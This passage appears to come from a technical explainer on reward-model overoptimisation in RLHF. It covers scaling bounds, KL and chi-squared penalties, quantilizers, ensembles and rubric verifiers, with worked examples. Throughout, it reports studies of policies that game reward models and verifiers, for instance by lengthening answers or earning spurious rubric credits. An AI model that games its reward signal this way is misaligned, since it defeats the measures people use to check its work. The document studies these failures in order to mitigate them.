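Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the best achievable gain grows extremely slowly with the number of comparisons, M, roughly as the square root of log M.

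They start from a simplified model. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs, which someone chose without knowing the rewards. The policy then sees the labels and a new prompt, and picks a suitable response while keeping its KL divergence from a reference policy within a budget K. The theorem states that its average gain over the reference policy is at most

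σ × √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

The limit involving K holds however much data there is, and the limit involving M holds however far the policy moves. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels contain no information about any other response, and choosing one that nobody compared gains nothing on average. The policy can at best find the best suitable response among those compared. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses are suitable, and a version of the earlier bound on the highest of many normal draws gives the second limit.

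If every response suits every prompt (p = 1), the ceiling imposed by the data is:

| Comparisons | Highest possible gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77 |
| 30,000 | 4.69 |
| 300,000 | 5.16 |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59 |

Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by 10%. In the supervised theorem, ten times as much data cuts the error margin by more than two-thirds. Both can be true because the reward model can become very accurate on responses like the labelled ones while the best of those responses improves only slightly. Extra data helps more when labels carry over poorly between prompts, and with p = 0.001 the same tenfold increase raises the ceiling by 25%.

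The ceiling is nearly achievable. With 300,000 comparisons, annotators could compare every pair among 774 responses. If the labels are noiseless, these comparisons give the full ranking, and the best of the 774 is about 3.2σ above average. Aouad and colleagues prove that when M and K are large, a construction of this kind comes within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling, even if the labels are noisy.

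The assumption that rewards are independent is strong. Developers fit reward models because judgements of some responses give information about similar ones, and the simplified model includes this only through p. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the law describes real reward models.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and paired the responses to give up to 300,000 comparisons. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, applied best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They also reweighted the same responses exponentially, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

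When the labels had no noise, the curve a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n sampling, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels lowered the fit to around 95% or 96%. Returns to extra data therefore clearly diminish, at least in this setting. The exact formula is less certain, because log M fitted about as well as √(log M) for the smallest proxy, and √(log M) fitted better only for the two larger proxies in noiseless tests.

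The fits also leave a and b free, so they test the shape of the growth but not the predicted ceiling. The experiments increased the number of comparisons only by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons for each. The earlier bounds showed that labels on new prompts help more than further labels on old ones, so collecting more comparisons on a fixed set of prompts might help even less.

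A developer without a gold model would also find it hard to reach these peaks, because Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to locate them. Their fits don't measure how far the gold score drops after the peak, and the theorem doesn't predict a drop. The proxy in the theorem's proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the labels. The policy's average proxy score therefore equals its average true reward, so further optimisation can stop helping but can't do harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that score some responses higher than their data justify.

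### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the gold model made the same mistake as those labellers, it would score the fake grasp as a success.

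In the riddle, a milder case of the problem, the gold model scored the pothole slightly above the sponge, the standard answer. The gold model is a fitted reward model too, so its scores also become less reliable on strange responses. Any mistake it shares with the proxy makes the measured gap too small.

Learning from a gold model is also probably easier than learning from people. Gao and colleagues' proxies had the same architecture as the gold model, and its labels were perfectly consistent, whereas people often disagree. Both differences suggest that the experiments understate the gap, although a gold model could also overstate it by underrating good but unfamiliar responses. Aouad and colleagues' study is more realistic in both respects, since its gold model and proxies came from different model families and some of its labels were noisy. But it leaves human preferences and actual policy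 training to future work.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to judge which response was better. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. However, GPT-4 is still a model and can make some of the same mistakes as the models it judges.

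### Does held-out accuracy predict the quality of the policy?

A reward model's accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n sampling fairly well, but it predicts the results of reinforcement learning poorly once the model is reasonably good.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one right response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then used each to select the best of 16 responses on tasks such as maths, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87. Best-of-16 sampling stays close to the reference policy, with a KL divergence of 1.8 nats and a coverage coefficient of about 2.9, so the theory also predicts that accuracy should matter here.

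Malik and colleagues then trained a language model with reinforcement learning against 17 of the reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data, while very weak ones gave worse results. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. In these cases, some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These results are for the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't include any decline later in training.

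*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised chat scores mainly by making responses longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept lengths stable and gave the best chat results. Benchmark scores tracked reward model quality overall, but a higher score didn't reliably mean a better policy.

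One reason is that an accurate reward model can score responses too similarly. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of a response according to how far its score exceeds the average. A reward model that scores three responses 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, but training on those scores gives almost no increase in the probability of the best one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of the scores. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. In best-of-n sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

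They tested this with a gold model and reward models trained on different mixtures of responses, some from UltraFeedback and some from the policy they were about to train. They also built a reward model that ranked everything exactly as the gold model did but with small differences in score:

| Reward model | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance of scores |
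|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, small differences | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfectly accurate model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlation with the gain in gold score was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and 0.83 for variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial perfect model, and the comparison included only seven reward functions, one of which was the gold model itself. But the first three rows of the table show a more general problem. A standard benchmark would rate the model trained on UltraFeedback far above the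 one trained on the policy's responses, although the UltraFeedback model is worse at judging the responses the policy initially produces. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile worked poorly for training policies and tended to cause reward hacking.

More training can fix slow learning but not overoptimisation. In long enough runs against an imperfect reward model, the gold score levelled off sooner than in runs trained on the gold score itself, and sometimes fell. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters more in long runs than in short ones.

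Some reward model errors can help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer worth 0 with probability 60%, a mediocre one worth 0.6 with probability 39% and an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%. The average reward is 0.244. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the push towards each answer is its probability times its advantage over the average. The push is 0.139 for the mediocre answer and only 0.008 for the excellent one, so training initially favours the mediocre answer. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer gets a positive push.

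They also prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly matter. This is consistent with the earlier example of rare, overrated responses because the result covers a fixed training time, and the probability that counts as "sufficiently rare" shrinks exponentially as that time grows. Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

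A reward model can also be right for the wrong reasons. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two language models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better response. On three benchmarks their accuracy was almost the same, but one of them, RRM-32B, gave unsound reasons for its correct choices much more often:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
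|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

A reward model might prefer a kind reply to an upset user for an unsound reason, such as the reply containing a bulleted list. Lai and colleagues trained the same policy against each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed in performance. The collapse would make sense if the policy had learned to add bulleted lists instead of kindness. The two reward models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but it does show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to opposite outcomes.

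### Reward models that work only once

A good policy doesn't prove that the reward model is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained each agent together with a reward model, repeatedly adding comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The labels came from a known reward function, so they could measure both agents' performance exactly.

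One task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. Training the first agent for longer without adding comparisons made it better but made the new agent worse. With 8 million training steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, whereas with 1 million they covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model from the longer run was trained on too little bad running to guide an agent that is just starting to learn. The data covered the final policy but not the policies an agent had to pass through to reach it.

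A simpler task shows how this can happen. An agent gets a reward for staying in the inner of two rooms. The first agent rarely left that room, so its data covered little of the outer one, and the reward model sometimes scored places there higher than anywhere in the inner room. Some new agents went to those places and earned almost no true reward, while others did better than the first agent. Averaging five reward models solved the problem here because their false high scores were in different places and partly cancelled out.

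Both tasks are very simple, and the harm from extra training didn't appear in the two-room task. Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic control, blood sugar management and a pandemic. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed almost optimally in all three. In the blood sugar task, however, performance got worse when training ran for much longer than it had during the correction.

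### Rubrics instead of a single score

Developers increasingly replace the single score with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. A rubric makes the reward easier to inspect, but the policy can still exploit the verifier's mistakes and the rubric's omissions.

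Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong verifier. Three stronger models from different companies then graded the same responses with the same rubrics. Before training, the weak verifier agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong verifier agreed on 92% of each.

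With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. The researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at each checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one. On medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak verifier in the same way as the smaller one.

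The medical policies were also tested on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The score of the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended. The weak verifier's own reward did not reflect the decline. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same rise and fall when rubric-trained policies are tested on tasks unlike those in training.

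A better verifier therefore closed much of the first gap but didn't close the second. On medical questions, judges using the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong verifier to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Judges from the same three model families, working without a rubric, preferred the original on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

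Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics themselves are responsible. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained policy wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. The judges were also models, although they agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another. HealthBench's rubrics also mostly reward inclusion, so the rising HealthBench score under the strong verifier doesn't establish which judges were right.

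## Does keeping the policy close to its starting point restore the guarantee?

This section assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. Keeping the policy close to the reference policy then restores the guarantee if "close" means that no response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy. Developers usually measure closeness by KL divergence, and keeping that small is a weaker condition because a rare response can still become common.

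### A cap on the density ratio

Best-of-n sampling has a cap of this kind built in. It can only return a response that is among the n draws, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most n times the chance of drawing the response once. No response therefore becomes more than n times as likely, whatever scores the reward model assigns. If ε is the reward model's mean absolute error over the reference policy's responses, then

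|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ nε.

In the example of rare, overrated responses, ε was 0.0015. Best-of-16 returns a bad response 1.6% of the time, and the bound and the actual gap are both 0.024. Best-of-1,000 returns a bad response 63% of the time, and the gap grows to 0.95. The bound grows to 1.5, which adds no information because no response has an error larger than that.

Best-of-n doesn't quite reach the highest score that its cap allows. If no response may become more than k times as likely, the highest-scoring policy picks at random from the top 1/k of the reference policy's responses, giving each k times its usual probability. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed agents that work this way, called quantilizers, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the main result, which is that an agent that picks at random from the top 10%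 of actions has at most 10 times the expected cost of the distribution it started from. As with best-of-n, this is because multiplying every probability by at most 10 multiplies any average cost by at most 10. The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, so the designer doesn't need to know what the cost is.

The supervised argument also applies to quantilizers, because the gap between score and true reward is at most kε for every policy under the cap. By the same chain of inequalities as before, the quantilizer is at most 2kε worse than the best policy under the cap, which is k times the supervised bound of 2ε. In the example, k = 16, so the bound is 0.048.

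The guarantee depends on how safe the starting distribution is. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey (2019) defends the assumption that it is fairly safe, arguing that people who write a reward function may forget some failures but shouldn't forget the ones they often commit themselves. MIRI's summary adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top eighth of actions at each of two decisions, some pairs of actions become 64 times as likely, and all the harm may lie in those pairs. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the idea as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

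### What a KL limit allows

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so even a very large ratio adds little to it. If a policy moves all its probability onto an event that originally had probability p, its divergence from the starting point is ln(1/p) nats. That is 6.9 nats for a failure that happens once in 1,000 responses, and only 13.8 for one in a million. The divergence is much smaller if the failure becomes common but not universal. Best-of-16 has a divergence of about 1.8 nats and raises the rate of the one-in-1,000 failure to 1.6%. Another policy with the same divergence could produce that failure 36% of the time.

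A KL limit does give a guarantee if the reward model's errors have light enough tails. Write e for the error, K for KL(π‖π_ref), and suppose e averages zero over the reference policy's responses. For some λ > 0, let Q be the distribution that multiplies the probability of each reference response by exp(λe)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(λe) under the reference policy. A KL divergence is never negative, so

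0 ≤ KL(π‖Q) = K − λ × (the average of e over π) + ln Z.

Rearranging gives

the average of e over π ≤ (K + ln Z)/λ.

Now suppose that Z is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ, as it is for normal errors with standard deviation σ. The right-hand side is then at most K/λ + λσ²/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2K)/σ, which gives

Ĵ(π) − J(π) ≤ σ√(2K).

This bound is good when the errors are normally distributed. Keeping the best of 1,000 responses produces a policy with a divergence of 5.9 nats from the starting policy, so with σ = 1 the gap is at most 3.44. The actual gap was 2.29, while the bound from the coverage coefficient was 22.4.

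The inequality is of little use when the reward model overrates a few rare responses. At β = 20 the policy's divergence is 6.4 nats, and the smallest σ that satisfies the condition on Z is 0.40. This gives a bound of 1.45, barely below the largest possible error, 1.5. The root-mean-square error, 0.047, is too small to serve as σ because the condition must hold for every λ, including values so large that the rare errors dominate the average. Using it would give a limit of 0.17, but the actual gap is 1.43. A held-out test can measure the root-mean-square error well, but σ depends on errors that may be too rare to appear in the test.

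Clipping the log ratios weakens the limit further, because the penalty stops rising with the density ratio beyond the clipping point. Tang and colleagues note that more samples don't remove the resulting mismatch with the intended objective.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit gives no protection when the scores of the reference policy's responses have a finite mean and a heavy upper tail. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. Under these conditions, for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average score above the target.

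The policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high level t from p, its value under the reference policy, to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these responses scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average score. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/t) × ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t rises, while the gain in average score remains.

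Suppose a reference response has an error above t with probability 1/t³. If a policy raises the total probability of errors above 1,000 to 1%, the average error rises by about 15, and the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000 increases the average error by the same amount, with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the errors had a standard normal distribution instead, an average error of 15 would require a divergence of at least 112 nats.

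If the true reward has light tails, a policy with almost no divergence can't have a true reward much above the reference policy's, so its high score is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The proof doesn't require errors to be independent of the true reward. It applies to language models because generating a token only appends it to the text, and the score depends only on the finished response.

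The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also do well on the penalised objective and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many inputs, so the distribution of its scores can resemble a heavy-tailed one only up to some point. Bounding the scores rules out the problem, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading agent whose profits and losses are clipped has no incentive to stop a loss from growing past the clipping point.

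Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger model to score 16,000 texts by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for sequences with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average score. These results are decent evidence against heavy tails in these two models. But a sample of 16,000 will usually miss anything rarer than about one in 16,000, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely, not certain.

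Light-tailed errors alone don't restore the guarantee either. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit if the errors are light-tailed and also independent of an unbounded true reward. The optimal policy under the KL penalty weights each response by exp(score/τ). When the score is the true reward plus an independent error, this weight splits into one factor for each, so the policy's true rewards follow the same distribution as if the reward model had made no errors. The errors only increase the policy's KL divergence from its starting point.

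This can fail when the reward model's errors depend on the true reward. In an example from the same paper, true rewards are standard normal, and the reward model is exact except on middling responses, those with true rewards between −1 and 1. Its errors on those responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Yet among responses scoring above 8, middling ones outnumber excellent ones by more than ten billion to one, so selecting for very high scores yields middling responses. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured.

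### Chi-squared penalties

The coverage coefficient is √(1 + χ²), so penalizing the chi-squared divergence also penalizes the factor that multiplies reward-model error. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this to build a practical form of pessimism.

Suppose the policy maximises its average score minus τ/2 times its chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. The best density ratio for a response is then

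w = 1 + (score − ν)/τ,

or zero if this is negative, where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ratio grows in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the example of rare, overrated responses with τ = 0.05, a bad response becomes 11 times as likely and bad responses make up 1.1% of the output. With a KL penalty of the same weight, they make up 95.7%.

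Better average accuracy also helps more under the chi-squared penalty than under the KL penalty. With the KL penalty, bad responses reached half of the output at 1/τ = 13.8, and making them a thousand times rarer only doubled that threshold. With the chi-squared penalty, the threshold is 1/τ = 999, and the same change raises it to about a million.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let η be the reward model's root-mean-square error over reference responses and C(π) = 1 + χ² as before, so that the gap for any policy is at most η√C(π). The average of two positive numbers is at least the square root of their product, so η√C(π) is at most τC(π)/2 + η²/(2τ). For the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised score and any other policy π\*,

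J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − τC(π̂)/2 − η²/(2τ)

≥ Ĵ(π\*) − τC(π\*)/2 − η²/(2τ)

≥ J(π\*) − η√C(π\*) − τC(π\*)/2 − η²/(2τ).

Because of the penalty, the three losses no longer depend on the learned policy's coverage. If τ = η/√C(π\*), they add up to 2η√C(π\*), which is again twice the error when π\* matches the data. A larger τ increases the second loss by keeping the policy too close to the reference policy, and a smaller τ increases the third by letting the policy exploit errors more.

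Huang and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for a method that learns directly from n comparisons. The method changes one line of DPO, replacing the log density ratio, ln w, with w + ln w. This amounts to using both the chi-squared and KL penalties. The chi-squared penalty provides the guarantee, and the KL penalty keeps every probability above zero, which the DPO derivation requires.

Huang and colleagues compare the KL penalty with their own on a problem with four possible responses. Suppose the data contain 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half of the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1 in 2,000, and otherwise gives a response worth 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but there is a 13.5% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the reward model may mix them up. No method can then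 find the best response, but a good method should still do as well as the safe one. With the best setting of τ, the policy trained with the KL penalty falls short of the safe response's value by 0.03, and the one trained with Huang and colleagues' penalty by about 0.003. The KL penalty does worse because a weak one puts too much probability on the wrong rare response, while a strong one leaves too much on the common response worth 0.

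The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the class of language models contains the best policy under the penalty and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Its bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best τ depends on C(π\*), which nobody knows in advance. Setting τ without using C(π\*) still gives a guarantee, but the regret bound then grows in proportion to C(π\*) instead of its square root.

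### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from correlation instead of average error. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average remainder under a new policy is at most √χ². If the proxy gain is g, then

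true gain ≥ ( g − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r.

The developer can estimate g and χ². The policy is certain to beat the base policy when g exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²). For best-of-n with normally distributed scores, that requires the following correlations:

| Responses drawn | Correlation needed to guarantee an improvement |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 |

These figures are for the worst case. With independent normal errors the correlation was 0.71, and the best of 1,000 responses was still a large improvement.

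A low average error doesn't ensure a positive correlation. In the example of rare, overrated responses, the reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.047, but the standard deviation of the true reward is smaller still, at 0.032. Scores and true rewards vary only because of the bad responses, and the reward model scores those above the good ones, so the correlation is −1. An error figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the true reward varies.

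For tasks with several steps, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but took the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They compared penalties in several simulations and in RLHF, where a larger reward model supplied the true reward. Higher numbers are better:

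| Training | RLHF | Blood sugar (thousands) | Pandemic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 16.37 | −72.6 | −12.26 |
| Proxy, no penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 | −29.57 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 | −12.20 |
| Chi-squared on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 | −12.29 |
| KL on situations and actions | same as on actions | −48.9 | −11.73 |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | same as on actions | −47.6 | −11.17 |

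Some penalty was essential, and in the two simulations most of the further gain came from including situations in the penalty. The advantage of chi-squared over KL was small. In RLHF it was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of the KL result across random seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Their theorem can certify that a policy is an improvement, but it doesn't ensure that any policy will meet its conditions.

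Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In standard deviations, the worst-case gain has an exact formula:

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

This bound is never lower than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, and it becomes positive under exactly the same condition. The new objective can therefore be better for choosing among policies, but it can't certify any policy that the older bound doesn't.

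In experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method and were competitive on the true reward. Both methods estimate the density ratio with a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the older method undertrained this network. Training it more thoroughly reduced visits to situations that the reference policy never reached, though they say the network may still miss rare events.

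The correlation r is unknown too. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for blood sugar, with 0.4 for RLHF. If 0.4 were the real correlation and scores were normally distributed, the formula would guarantee an improvement for best-of-3 but not for best-of-4.

### Ensembles and sign robustness

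Instead of limiting the policy, a developer can give less weight to scores that seem unreliable. One way is to train several reward models separately, as an ensemble, and have the policy maximise their lowest score, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. This is another approximation to pessimism. Like evaluation with a second reward model, it helps only where the models' errors differ. If three models score a bad response 0.5, 0.5 and −1, taking the lowest score gives it −1, but if all three score it 0.5, it still gets 0.5, the same as with any one of them.

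Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) review evidence on ensembles of reward models in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Coste and colleagues (2024) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking in experiments where a gold model supplies the true reward. However, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that policies still exploit superficial features that every member of the ensemble rewards.

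Ono and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs only one reward model. A response's advantage is its score minus the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features, so the advantage is A = w · (h − h̄), where w is the list of weights, h the response's features and h̄ the group's average features. Changing the weights by a total distance of d changes A by at most d × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can flip the sign is therefore

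Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − d/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first has features at distance 1 from the average and the second at distance 5. Then Δ is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so with d = 0.2 their advantages become 0.3 and −0.5. Training still reinforces the first response, but it now makes the second less likely, because a small change in the weights could remove its advantage.

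Ono and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and on following general instructions. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response written by a person:

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.7% | 27.3% | 35.6% | 37.8% |
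| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 89.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 38.3% |
| Sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% |

The new method helped most where ordinary training did badly, and made little difference elsewhere. For summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a method that changes how the reward model is trained did better than all of these, at 78.3%. The researchers gave the ensemble smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, but larger ones didn't improve its result with Pythia 1B. They used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

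Sign robustness doesn't replace a limit on how far the policy moves from its starting point. When Ono and colleagues reduced the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual weight, the gold score collapsed with or without their method. They also don't prove a bound on regret. Δ measures how sensitive a score is to the last layer's weights, not whether the score is right. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the reward model's preference for length can be very robust and still wrong.

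### What a tighter limit costs

Each of these inequalities holds for any function of the response, including the true reward. A policy within K nats of the reference policy can therefore improve the true reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ now describes the spread of the true reward rather than that of the error. Aouad and colleagues' upper bound contains the same term.

Whatever stops a rare failure from becoming common also stops a rare success. The table sets each limit at the value that best-of-16 has, and shows the highest frequency the limit allows for two rare events:

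| Limit | A failure with probability 1 in 1,000 | An excellent response with probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio of at most 16 | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 7.3 | 8.6% | 0.27% |
| KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats | 36% | 17% |

Of the three, KL protects least against the failure, but it is also the only one that allows the excellent response to become common. This may be partly why it works well in practice when the reward model happens to be right about rare responses.

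A tight limit sacrifices less when the possible gains are less extreme. If scores are accurate and normally distributed, responses picked from the top sixteenth average 1.97 standard deviations above the mean, and those picked from the top thousandth average 3.37. The looser limit therefore raises the benefit by 71% but multiplies the bound on the error by 62.5. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of the highest-scoring responses are really good, and those responses are very rare in a dataset drawn from the reference policy.

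## Do fresh labels on the policy's own outputs restore the guarantee?

Fresh labels restore the guarantee for the policy that produced the labelled responses, but they don't cover the new policy that the next update creates. If a developer keeps labelling and retraining, online learning theory gives a guarantee about the average round, which is enough when no single bad response can do much harm.

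### What one round of labels provides

Suppose annotators rate 10,000 responses from the current policy on a scale from 0 to 1. If their ratings are right on average, the one-function bound puts the mean rating within 0.014 of the policy's average true reward, with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't involve the reward model. The same ratings also measure the reward model's error on this policy's responses. The coverage coefficient is 1 because the rated responses come from the policy itself.

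Optimisation also makes errors easier to find. In the example of rare, overrated responses, 1,000 labels on the reference policy's responses could easily miss the bad ones. At β = 20, the bad responses make up nearly all of the trained policy's output, so a few labels on that output would reveal the error.

The problem can return when training resumes, because the corrected reward model may overrate other responses. Limiting how much each update changes the policy bounds this error. Let ε be the retrained reward model's mean absolute error over the current policy's responses, and suppose the next policy makes no response more than twice as likely as the current policy does. The average score then differs from the average true reward by at most ε for the current policy and at most 2ε for the next. If the average score rises by g, the average true reward rises by at least g − 3ε.

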